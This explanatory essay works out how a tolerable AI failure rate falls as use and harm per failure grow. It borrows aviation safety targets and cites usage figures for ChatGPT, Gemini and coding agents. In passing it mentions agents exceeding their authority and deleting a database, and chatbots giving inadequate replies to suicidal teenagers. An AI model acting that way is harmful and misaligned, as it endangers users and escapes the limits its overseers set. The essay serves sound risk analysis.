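# How growing use and rising capability lower the failure rate that AI systems must meet

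## What is a required failure rate, and why does it fall over time?

A required failure rate is the highest rate at which an AI system can fail while the total harm from its failures stays within a chosen limit. It depends on that limit, how much people use the system, and how much harm a failure does on average. The required rate falls as use grows. It also falls as capability rises, if a more capable system can do more harm each time it fails. A system whose failure rate stays the same can therefore exceed the required rate once its use and capability have grown enough.

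Aviation regulators have worked with numerical limits on failure since the 1960s. The arithmetic carries over to AI with little change.

### The quantities, in one everyday example

Google's AI Overviews are the AI-written answers at the top of its search results. The startup Oumi, working for the New York Times, checked 4,326 Google searches with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Chandler (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews* that the answers were accurate 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% of the time with the later Gemini 3.

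A *failure* is an output or action of an AI system that breaks a stated requirement, whether by mistake, under attack or through misaligned behaviour (the system acting against what its developer or user intended). Here the requirement is accuracy, so a wrong Overview is a failure. The *failure rate*, p, is failures divided by opportunities to fail, which is 9% of answers with Gemini 3. *Exposure*, N, is the number of those opportunities in a period. *Severity*, s, is the average harm done by one failure, averaged over errors as minor as a wrong film release date and as serious as a wrong medicine dose that could put someone in hospital. The *harm budget*, B, is the total expected harm that somebody accepts over the period. The press coverage mentions no published harm budget for AI Overviews.

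Exposure, the number of opportunities to fail, is hard to measure. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. TechSpot turned Oumi's test into more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which assumes that one search in ten ends in a wrong Overview. Chandler's figure from the same test is 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. Nine per cent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so Chandler's figure holds only if roughly half of all searches count as opportunities to fail. On either estimate, as The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) points out, answers that are right nine times in ten still produce tens of millions of errors every hour.

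Google says the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. An obvious worry is that the benchmark questions are not a sample of what people type into a search box. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the general point that a failure rate depends on where a system is used. For a system that detects people on railway tracks, a sensitivity of 99.9999% means one miss in a million only in the environment where the system is expected to run.

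The definition of failure matters just as much. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 risky prompts to several language models, 100 times each. If only harmful replies count, Google's small Gemma model fails 5,361 times per 100,000 replies and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 1,262 times. If replies that merely neglect to refuse count too, the figures are 19,504 and 1,715. If gibberish counts as well, GPT-OSS jumps to 7,821 and Gemma stays where it was. So Gemma is about four times worse, eleven times worse or two and a half times worse, on identical replies. (These are rates per risky prompt. They say little about ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless.)

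### From a budget to a rate

If a system has N opportunities to fail in a period and fails at rate p, then

expected failures = N × p

and, since each failure does harm s on average,

expected harm = N × p × s.

To keep expected harm within the budget, N × p × s must be no larger than B. Dividing both sides by N × s gives

required failure rate = B / (N × s).

Formal definitions of risk often leave out exposure. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and mentions reach and scale only in its separate definition of "systemic risk". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity, following a 1981 formulation by Kaplan and Garrick. This gives the expected harm of one use, which must be multiplied by the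 number of uses, N, to get the total expected harm.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that shows how much N can matter. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots answer American teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, so a comparison of failure rates alone would rank them as equals. But Yu and colleagues estimated that gpt-5.6-sol has about 46,200 such conversations a month and claude-sonnet-5 has 2,300, and the resulting burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model. The inputs are rough (platform shares, an assumed number of chats per teenager), and nobody observed the harm itself.

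Severity in the formula, s, is the average over *all* failures, including those caught before they did any harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits it into two factors: the chance that a failure leads to harm once the safeguards have acted, and the size of the harm if it does. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a stylised example in which a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, 3% of them involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. When 85% of failures go through unchecked, the average failure costs $42,500 and the expected monthly loss is $1,275,000. When human reviewers catch 85% of them, the average failure costs $7,500 and the expected loss is $225,000. The model fails equally often in both cases, but the reviewers lower s, so the required failure rate for a given budget is more than five times as high with them in place.

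### A worked example

A chatbot that answers one billion queries a day and fails once per million queries produces 1,000 failures a day. If one failure at today's severity counts as one unit of harm, and the developer accepts at most 1,000 units a day, the chatbot is exactly at its limit.

Now suppose use grows to 2.5 billion queries a day. The old failure rate would produce 2,500 failures a day, so holding the count at 1,000 requires a rate of 1,000 / 2.5 billion, or 4 in 10 million. Then suppose a more capable version replaces the system, and each failure does three times the harm. The budget now allows only 333 failures a day, and the required rate drops to about 1.3 in 10 million, which is 7.5 times stricter than at the start (2.5 × 3).

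| | Queries per day | Severity | Daily harm at 1 failure per million | Required rate per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Use grows | 2.5 billion | 1 | 2,500 | 4 in 10 million |
| Severity also triples | 2.5 billion | 3 | 7,500 | about 1.3 in 10 million |

### How fast the required rate falls

Because the formula is a ratio, its growth form is simple. Taking logarithms gives

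ln(required rate) = ln B − ln N − ln s,

and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of the required rate = growth rate of B − growth rate of N − growth rate of s.

With a constant budget the first term is zero, and the required rate shrinks at the combined speed of the other two. (These are continuous growth rates. Yearly percentages have to be multiplied up: 100% growth in one factor and 50% in the other make a threefold increase.)

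Suppose, for illustration, that use doubles every 12 months and severity every 8. Each month, use grows by 1/12 of a doubling and severity by 1/8. Their product grows by 1/12 + 1/8 = 5/24 of a doubling per month, so the required rate halves every 24/5 = 4.8 months, much faster than under either trend alone. The required rate falls by a factor of 5.7 after one year. After two years it falls by a factor of 32, which turns a limit of one in a million into one in 32 million. A developer that halved its failure rate every year would still see total harm grow 2.8-fold annually.

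Failure rates tend to improve in steps, when a developer releases a new model, while use keeps growing between releases. A model that only just meets the required rate at release will therefore miss it a week later. If use doubles yearly and the model stays in service for six months, its failure rate must be about 1.4 times lower than the launch-day requirement to stay within budget to the end, even if the severity of failures stays constant.

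People in aviation reached the same rule in words. *Safety is no accident* (2001), a notice in an aerospace journal, cited a forecast that the number of civil aircraft would double in a decade and concluded that the fatality rate must fall at least as fast as the fleet grows. Others at the time predicted a serious airline accident every week because they feared that airlines could not cut accident rates fast enough to keep up with growth. FlightGlobal's *Airline safety is unquestionably getting better* later called that forecast "highly inaccurate". The formula gives the rate a system must reach, but whether the system reaches it is an empirical question.

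### Failures that must not happen even once

For some failures, the right measure is the probability that they happen at all, rather than the expected count. One example is a model giving someone working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands.

If one query avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and queries are independent, then N queries all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

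1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), and the chance of at least one failure is approximately

1 − e^(−Np).

The chance of at least one failure depends on Np, the expected number of failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, that chance is 9.5% over 100,000 queries and 63% over a million. Over a billion queries, the expected number of failures is 1,000, and the chance of getting through the day without one is effectively zero.

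When Np is small, the chance of at least one such failure is nearly equal to Np. If someone accepts a probability c of any such failure in a period, the required rate is therefore about c / N. At a billion queries a day, a 1% chance per day requires a rate of one in 100 billion, and a 1% chance per year requires one in 36 trillion. Greater exposure tightens this limit exactly as it tightened the other one. Severity affects the choice of c, since a worse outcome is a reason to accept a smaller chance of it.

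Real queries differ in how likely they are to produce the bad behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability p_i of doing so. They write the chance of at least one occurrence as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), which is one minus the product of the individual chances of avoiding it. In their experiments, much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

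Independence matters more here than it did for the budget. The expected number of failures is the same whether or not queries are independent, although Broadwater states the formula for it with that assumption. As Srivastava notes, expected losses add up even when the events are related, but dependence matters for everything beyond the mean. Suppose our chatbot has no scattered failures, but one faulty update causes 365,000 failures on a single day of the year. The yearly average is still 1,000 a day, but nothing fails on the other 364 days, so the formula that makes a failure nearly certain every day is wrong. The bad day may also be far worse than 365 ordinary ones, because the people who normally clean up after a failure have to deal with all of them at once. Since a single model can serve millions of users, shared causes of failure are a realistic concern.

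### What has to be in place before the formula means anything

N, p and s must all refer to the same known unit of exposure, because the number for a given risk depends on the unit. For example, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives the same risk of a lavatory fire as 2.5 in 10 million per flight and 1.5 in 10 million per flight hour.

The gap between units is far wider for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions with tools. If an agent makes 200 model queries per task and fails once per million queries, about one task in 5,000 contains a failure. An agent advertised at one failure per 10,000 tasks would fail once per two million queries. That is half as often as a chatbot advertised at one failure per million queries, even though the agent's advertised rate is a hundred times higher.

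That conversion assumes that all tasks are equally long, that one bad step does not make the next more likely, that the agent never repairs its own mistakes, and that a bad step always means a failed task. The last assumption is often false. Srivastava points out that an agent can exceed its authority and still give a correct final answer, or take only permitted steps and give a wrong one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) lets testers treat either a single response or an agent's entire trajectory as the tested output. But the severity of a failure changes with the unit. A bad chat reply is a paragraph that someone may or may not believe, while a failed agent task can mean a deleted database. A rate per query and a rate per task can be compared only after calculating the expected harm for each over the same period.

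An estimate of average severity can also be misleading when rare failures cause most of the harm. If, out of every million failures, 999,999 cost a dollar and one costs a billion dollars, the average is about $1,001. At 1,000 failures a day, the billion-dollar failure happens about once every three years, so an analyst who estimates s from the first year's records has about a 70% chance of getting one dollar and setting a required failure rate a thousand times too loose. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average. Data on severity are also scarce. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way.

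The usual solution to this is to give each class of failure its own budget. *RADE* (2026), a framework for judging whether a deployed language model is worth its costs, assigns a separate probability per request to each kind of failure and treats severe harm as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". The FAA similarly limits the probability of a failure condition per flight hour to the order of 1 in 1,000 if it is minor, 1 in 100,000 if major, 1 in 10 million if hazardous and 1 in a billion if catastrophic. These limits would hold expected harm per hour equal across the classes only if each class were a hundred times worse than the one before.

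Finally, someone has to choose B. The FAA's strictest limit, one failure per billion flight hours, goes back to such a choice, and its derivation is crude but easy to follow. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the ceiling equally among them, which left one per billion hours for each.

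Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that none of the major regulatory frameworks for AI defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They argue that a competent authority should first set an acceptable failure probability, as a value judgement, and that engineers should then test against it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) instead proposes that the organisation running the system make this choice, jointly between its legal, compliance, product and machine-learning teams, and suggests a tolerance of 0.1% undetected failures for the most sensitive uses.

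*Evaluation Blindness* sets its budget as a number of severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests, so the total it allows grows with traffic. If the total budget B rises in proportion to the number of requests N, the required rate falls only when severity rises. The FAA's limits per flight hour work the same way, and they have not changed since the Concorde. Transport Canada's *Background* on safety management starts instead from the total number of accidents. It was written when the accident rate had levelled off but air traffic was still growing, and it assumes that the public would not accept any appreciable rise in the number of accidents, so the rate must keep falling.

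## Should the total harm stay constant as use grows?

If the number of flights doubles, a fixed limit on the number of accidents requires the accident rate to halve, while fixed limits per flight hour, like the FAA's, let the number of failures double. Anyone who sets a harm budget B for an AI system can likewise keep B constant or let it grow with use. They can also derive B from the cost of preventing failures, or compare the AI system with whatever it replaces.

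### Constant total harm

The usual argument for a constant total is that people react to the disasters they hear about and rarely know how many flights or queries went well. Weener (1992), a chief engineer at Boeing, warned in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* that the public would take a rising number of crashes as a sign of worsening safety, even though the rate was far lower than in earlier decades. A 1991 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?*, said that the airline industry could not survive the number of accidents then forecast for 2005, although the accident rate would still be falling.

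Other reasons do not depend on public opinion. Courts, hospitals and bank fraud teams can handle only so many cases, and their capacity does not grow just because AI use does. Growing use also affects bystanders, since someone who never uses an AI system can still lose money to a scam that a criminal wrote with one. If use grows tenfold at a constant failure rate, that person's risk grows roughly tenfold, and they may get nothing in return.

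The difficulty is deciding whose total to hold constant. If every developer gets the same limit on total harm, a company with 1% of the traffic is allowed to fail a hundred times as often per query as one with all of it, and ten companies together are allowed to do ten times the harm of one. EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005), guidance on a safety rule for European air traffic management, warns that someone could "unscrupulously" divide one system into several, each of which uses up the full limit. So the total has to cover a whole industry or region, and an authority then has to share it out.

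### Constant risk per use

Suppose that 999 hospitals use an AI system to read scans, and another one adopts it. If the total harm must stay constant, the first 999 have to meet a stricter standard, although nothing has changed for their patients. If the risk per use stays constant instead, each patient faces the same risk as before, and the extra harm comes with extra correct diagnoses. If the system was worth using at one hospital, it is hard to see why it would not be worth using at a thousand. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives a related reason to look at rates: the numbers of flights and accidents both vary from year to year, so the accident rate shows trends better than the yearly count.

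This argument works best when growth comes from new users. When the same people use a system more, each person's risk rises even if the risk per use does not. Someone who sends one query a day to a system that fails once per million queries has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of encountering a failure in a year. At a hundred queries a day, the chance is about 1 in 27. Later queries may also be worth less than earlier ones, since people tend to start with the uses that help them most. The argument is also weak for bystanders, who bear the risk of other people's queries.

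### Weighing the cost of safety against the harm

An economist would choose the failure rate p that minimizes the cost of preventing failures plus the expected harm from those that remain, without setting a harm budget in advance. The answer depends on how the cost of safety grows with use, as two illustrative cases show.

In the first, a developer pays for safety once, in training, and all queries share the benefit. Let the cost be c × ln(1/p), which means that every halving of the failure rate costs the same amount, about 0.69c. With N queries and harm s per failure,

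total cost = c × ln(1/p) + N × p × s.

The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to p is zero:

−c/p + N × s = 0, so p = c / (N × s).

The best failure rate is inversely proportional to use, even though nobody has imposed a cap. Substituting this p into N × p × s gives an expected harm of c for any N and s. So in this case the best policy keeps total expected harm constant, with B equal to c.

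Now suppose that the developer pays the same kind of cost on every query, for example for extra computation or a human check. The total becomes

total cost = N × c × ln(1/p) + N × p × s,

and N multiplies both terms, so it drops out when the derivative is set to zero. The best rate is p = c/s. It does not depend on use, and the expected harm, N × c, grows in step with the number of queries. This is a constant risk per use.

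The table compares the two cases when each failure does $10 of harm. The constant c is $1 million for one-off training and a tenth of a cent for the cost per query, so both cases start at the same point.

| How the developer pays for safety | Queries per year | Best failure rate | Expected harm | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in training | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $9.2 million |
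| Once, in training | 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $11.5 million |
| On every query | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $9.2 million |
| On every query | 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $92 million |

When the cost is shared across all queries, an extra $2.3 million of training prevents $9 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for a developer with ten times the traffic to reach a tenth of the failure rate. In practice, a developer pays both a shared training cost and a cost for each query. If a is the constant for training and b the constant for each query, the best failure rate is a/(N × s) + b/s. As use grows, this rate falls, then levels off near b/s.

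The answer depends heavily on the assumption that training cost grows logarithmically as the failure rate falls. If each halving of the failure rate instead doubles the training cost, so that the cost is c/p, the best failure rate is the square root of c/(N × s). A hundredfold growth in use then justifies only a tenfold improvement, and total harm rises tenfold. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm its system causes will also act as if s were a tenth as large, and in either of the two worked cases will choose a failure rate ten times too high.

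### Comparing AI with what it replaces

A count of AI failures leaves out the failures people would have caused without AI. Suppose a job involves 100 million decisions a year, and people do harm in one of every 1,000 while an AI system does equal harm in one of every 5,000. When the AI system handles 10% of the decisions, it causes 2,000 harmful failures and people cause 90,000. When it handles 90%, it causes 18,000 and people cause 10,000. Harm from AI has risen ninefold, but total failures have fallen from 92,000 to 28,000. A regulator who had capped AI failures at 2,000 by restricting use would have kept the total at 92,000.

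This result holds only to the extent that the AI system replaces human decisions. Many people ask a chatbot questions that they would otherwise have asked nobody. In this example the AI system fails one-fifth as often as the people, so it reduces total harm only if more than one use in five replaces a human decision. It may be hard to find out what users would have done otherwise, and developers have an interest in overestimating how many uses replace human decisions. The harm may also fall on different people than before, which the total doesn't show.

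Under all of these views, a more dangerous system must fail less often. If s doubles and nothing else changes, the required failure rate halves under a constant total, under a constant expected harm per use, and in both of the worked cost cases. An AI system that was just breaking even against what it replaces must also fail half as often to keep breaking even. The views differ on how the required rate should change as use grows.

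### Catastrophes that nobody can undo

A harm budget that grows with use is hardest to defend for an irreversible catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that kills most of humanity. Everyone would suffer such a pandemic, however much they use AI themselves, so if the risk per use stays constant, each person's risk rises with total use. The case for constant risk per use assumes that each user's risk stays the same, which isn't true of such a catastrophe.

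Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 in the first year. If the annual chance stays at that level, the chance over ten years is 1%. If the chance *per query* stays constant and use doubles every year, the ten-year chance is 64%. The benefits of extra use cannot offset this risk as they usually would, because the catastrophe would end those benefits too, and nobody could learn from the first failure.

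Even a constant yearly budget may be too high here, since a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to 9.5% over a century, and the total keeps rising after that. To limit the total chance over all future time, the yearly budget has to shrink. For example, if the yearly chance started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every decade, the total would stay below 2% forever.

The best argument for a larger harm budget is that wider use of AI could make other catastrophes less likely, for example by speeding up vaccine development, and so reduce the total risk. But anyone making this argument has to show that the *additional* use brings the reduction, because a few laboratories might develop the vaccines with a small fraction of the queries.

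### How aviation came to aim for a constant total

By 1990 the safety of jet airliners had stopped improving much. Weener put the rate of hull losses, accidents that destroy the aircraft, at about 1.5 per million flights for the previous 15 years. He projected that even if the rate kept falling gradually, growth in flights could add five accidents a year by 2005. Reporters at the Los Angeles Times expected a major accident somewhere in the world every two or three weeks by then (17 to 26 a year), and other forecasters spoke of one every week. Weener asked the industry to cut the rate fast enough to keep the number of accidents per year constant.

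At first, aviation's total harm rose as traffic grew. According to FlightGlobal, the 1990s had more fatal accidents and more deaths than the 1980s, even though the risk per flight was slightly lower and agencies had campaigned specifically to prevent such a rise. Many of their programmes worked slowly because they aimed to change attitudes or needed international agreement first. After a series of accidents, China's government instead held back the growth of its airlines until training and infrastructure had caught up, and safety improved markedly.

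People had warned the airlines that passengers would turn away if accidents became more frequent. Accidents did become more frequent, and traffic kept growing. This counts against the strongest version of the argument from public opinion, though governments did react. *Improving Air Safety* (Oster, Zorn and Strong, Issues in Science and Technology, 2001) reports that the accident rate of US jet carriers had levelled out in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the FAA expected commercial aviation to grow by 37% between 1999 and 2007. The Clinton administration had responded in 1998 with Safer Skies, a programme that aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% by 2007.

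That target was much stricter than a constant total. Growth of 37% calls for a 27% cut in the rate to keep the number of accidents level, whereas an 80% cut combined with the same growth would reduce the number by about 73%. Oster and his co-authors called it ambitious. They pointed out that the industry had already dealt with the most obvious causes of crashes, and that those remaining were rarer and often more complex. (In the terms of the cost calculation, each halving was becoming more expensive.)

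### From a constant number of accidents to a rate

Europe's air traffic strategy for the years after 2000 aimed to keep the number of accidents caused by air traffic management from increasing, however much traffic grew. A yearly count for a whole continent is of little use to an engineer designing a radar display, so EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management in Europe, turned the count into a rate. Its *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4, sets the maximum probability that air traffic management directly contributes to an accident of a commercial aircraft at 1.55 × 10^-8 per flight hour, or about one accident per 65 million hours. "Directly" means that the accident would not have happened without the failure in air traffic management.

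EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) gives the steps, so that countries can repeat them with their own data:

1. Take the yearly number of accidents from the historical record, which for the European figure covered 1988 to 1999, and multiply it by the share to which air traffic management directly contributed. EUROCONTROL used 2%.
2. Forecast the number of flight hours in 2015 from current traffic and its expected growth.
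3. Divide the yearly number of accidents from step 1 by the flight hours from step 2.

Suppose a region has ten accidents a year. Its limit is two per cent of that, or 0.2 accidents a year (one every five years), and the limit stays the same in 2015. If the region now flies 8 million hours a year, the limit allows 2.5 × 10^-8 accidents per hour. If it expects to fly 12.9 million hours in 2015, the required rate falls to 0.2 / 12.9 million, or 1.55 × 10^-8. This is the formula B / (N × s), using the future value of N and counting every accident as equally severe.

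The forecast of traffic does much of the work. EUROCONTROL documented the assumptions behind the European figure in a separate policy paper. For countries without a forecast of their own, the 2004 guidance offers growth rates of 2.5%, 3.6% and 4.7% a year and suggests the highest. Over the 12 years from 2003 to 2015, these would require the accident rate to fall by 26%, 35% and 42%. A later draft, EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, again recommends the high forecast, by then 5.3% a year, so that the target still holds if traffic grows quickly. It multiplies the 2004 accident rates by 0.55 to get targets for 2015. (Exact compensation for 5.3% growth would be 0.57; the draft subtracts 5.3% each year instead of dividing by 1.053.)

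Using different accident data and assumptions, the same draft gives 2.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour, which is 1.6 times the official limit, and describes this as good agreement given the uncertainties. A developer of AI systems should probably expect a required failure rate to be no more precise than that.

EUROCONTROL preferred not to change the limit often, because engineers would then be designing to a requirement that kept changing. Its *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) proposed a stricter limit of 10^-8 per flight hour for 2020, with a review every five years. The aim has lasted, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which develops new air traffic technology for Europe, also seeks to reduce the risk per flight hour so that the yearly number of fatal accidents to which air traffic management contributes does not increase, however much traffic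 grows.

*Air traffic management accident risk, part 2*, a critique of ESARR 4, argues that the rule misallocates scarce safety resources and diverts attention from real improvements. EUROCONTROL itself conceded in a draft that cutting every target in line with traffic is "very unlikely to be the optimal approach". The draft's data show that pilots made about 8% of their final approaches without precise vertical guidance, but those approaches accounted for 17 of the 20 fatal landing accidents between 1990 and 2002. Installing guidance equipment at more airports might therefore save more lives than applying the same percentage cut to the risk of guided approaches, which were already much safer.

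It is also hard to tell whether anyone meets such a limit. A country with a million flight hours a year that exactly met it would have one accident every 65 years on average. In *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, Brooker (2007) called the targets extremely demanding and noted that analysts have to judge safety on statistically incomplete evidence.

### The results, and where the comparison with AI fails

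The forecasters of the early 1990s were wrong about the number of accidents. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares 2016–2025 with the decade before. Departures rose by 22%, so an 18% cut in the fatal accident rate would have kept the number of fatal accidents constant. The rate fell by 60%, and the number fell by about half. Large commercial jets had 31 fatal accidents in the later decade, or one every 17 weeks. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops and recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025, or one every six or seven weeks.

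Boeing's figures leave out the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, because the international group that classifies accidents had not yet determined its type. The crash killed 241 people on board, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Including it would raise the number of fatal accidents from 31 to 32, but would increase the decade's 1,115 onboard deaths by more than a fifth. On IATA's count, accidents fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025 while deaths rose from 244 to 394. So even in aviation, it matters whether the budget limits accidents or deaths.

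These results show that an industry can cut its failure rate faster than use grows, and keep doing so for a long time. They are weaker evidence that numerical targets caused the improvement, because Boeing's statistics cover accidents of all kinds worldwide, while ESARR 4 applies only to the small share that European air traffic management directly causes.

Aviation also had far more time than AI developers may have. At the high forecast of 5.3% growth a year, air traffic takes 13 years to double. A later European risk scheme, described in *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, had to compensate for only 16% growth between 2007 and 2018. If use of an AI system doubled every year, it would grow by 22%, the same as in aviation's last decade, in less than four months. A regulator that reviewed its target every five years, as EUROCONTROL proposed, would find 32 times as much use at each review as at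 the one before.

EUROCONTROL could also leave severity out of the calculation. Its 2005 guidance advises against counting deaths explicitly, because the number depends on factors that air traffic management does not control, such as the size of the aircraft and the availability of rescue services. This simplification is reasonable for airliners because the number of people on board limits most of the harm, and the largest airliners have carried several hundred people since the 1970s. A constant number of crashes therefore means roughly constant harm over the long run. With AI, a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not, so total harm could rise even if the developer kept the number of failures constant.

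## How fast has AI use grown, and how many failures do small rates produce?

AI use has grown far faster than air traffic. According to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. If exposure per user and harm per failure had stayed the same, keeping total harm from rising would have required an eightfold cut in the failure rate in under two years.

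User growth has slowed since then. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. At that pace, the number doubles in about 20 months. "Collective" may include other OpenAI products, although the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) attributes all 1.2 billion to ChatGPT. Google's Gemini app has grown at about the same rate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before. These totals don't show which app has more users, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, but the growth rates are comparable.

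### Messages and tokens

A chatbot can fail each time it replies, so the number of users is only a rough measure of exposure. ChatGPT handled just over 1 billion queries a day in December 2024 and 2.5 billion about eight months later, according to Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Surpasses 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts, Challenging Search Engine Norms* (which misprints the first date as December 2025). That means queries doubled about every six months. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports even faster growth, with weekly messages rising more than 500% between July 2024 and July 2025.

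*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the average weekly user sent about 3.6 a day. If that average still held in September 2026, 1.2 billion users would have sent 4.3 billion messages a day. The statistics site Feedough gives 3 billion a day for August 2025, but that figure covers all OpenAI products, so the 20% difference from the 2.5 billion for ChatGPT alone may come entirely from the wider definition.

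Growth in messages can come from new users or from existing users who send more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026, excluded users who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and compared each remaining user's latest 28 days with their first 28. The data end on 31 May 2026, so only accounts opened by the end of November had reached six months, and the 50% figure comes from about six weeks of sign-ups.

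The average across all users need not rise by 50% every six months, because newcomers keep arriving. If newcomers send two messages a day and experienced users send three, the average stays at 2.5 for as long as the two groups are equal in size. Orland (2025) reported in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* that new users accounted for most of the growth up to mid-2025, and that use was levelling off among long-standing users.

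People who keep using ChatGPT also change what they use it for. After six months, they had tried twice as many of the 53 kinds of task that OpenAI distinguishes. A failure rate measured on people's first month of use may therefore be wrong for their sixth.

Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through an API, and OpenAI measures this traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI (2025) reported that the API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute by October 2025. The 2023 figure was 300 million a minute according to a transcript of the keynote on Coconote, and 200 million according to Willison's notes. Token traffic therefore grew twentyfold or thirtyfold, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold. Some of the growth in tokens probably added no opportunities to fail, because a model that reasons at length before answering uses many more tokens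 per answer.

### Agents

One request to an agent can set off many actions, and the agent can fail at any of them. The best public figures on agent use are for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Fortune (2026), Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in March 2026, more than three times as many as in early February, and was processing five times as many tokens a week. Tokens per user had therefore risen by up to two-thirds in about a month. OpenAI had released a new Codex model in February, so users may have been giving it longer tasks, or the model may have been using more tokens for the same tasks.

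By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, a fifth of them knowledge workers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). OpenAI then launched a second agent, ChatGPT Work. Together the two had about 10 million weekly users on 21 July, according to the software vendor Panto, which attributes the number to OpenAI, and over 35 million at the end of September, according to 三易生活. At that rate, the number of users doubles in under six weeks. ChatGPT Work was new in July, and this pace cannot last, because the agents would have more users than ChatGPT itself within seven months.

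| What was counted | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 100 million (Nov 2023) | 800 million (Oct 2025) | 8 months |
| OpenAI, weekly users | 800 million (Oct 2025) | 1.2 billion (Sept 2026) | 20 months |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million (Oct 2025) | 1 billion (Oct 2026) | 19 months |
| ChatGPT, messages per day | 1 billion (Dec 2024) | 2.5 billion (mid-2025) | 6 months |
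| OpenAI API, tokens per minute | 200–300 million (Nov 2023) | 6 billion (Oct 2025) | 5 months |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work, weekly users | 10 million (July 2026) | 35 million (Sept 2026) | 6 weeks |

If the budget and severity stay constant, the required failure rate halves in these same times, which range from 20 months to six weeks. A developer that sets separate budgets for chat and agents needs to use a different row for each.

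Even the last row may understate the growth in agents' exposure, which is the number of users times requests per user times actions per request. The published counts cover only the number of users. If each of the 35 million users gave an agent one request a day, and each request led to 50 actions, the agents would take 1.75 billion actions a day. That is 70% of the number of messages ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025, though this group is only about 3% of OpenAI's users. If the next version took 100 actions per request, exposure would double with no increase in users.

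Demand for such work is already large. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to ask ChatGPT to carry out a task or produce something. But OpenAI's regular public dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), excludes Codex and enterprise accounts, so it omits much of the fastest-growing use.

### Conversations that may distort beliefs or actions

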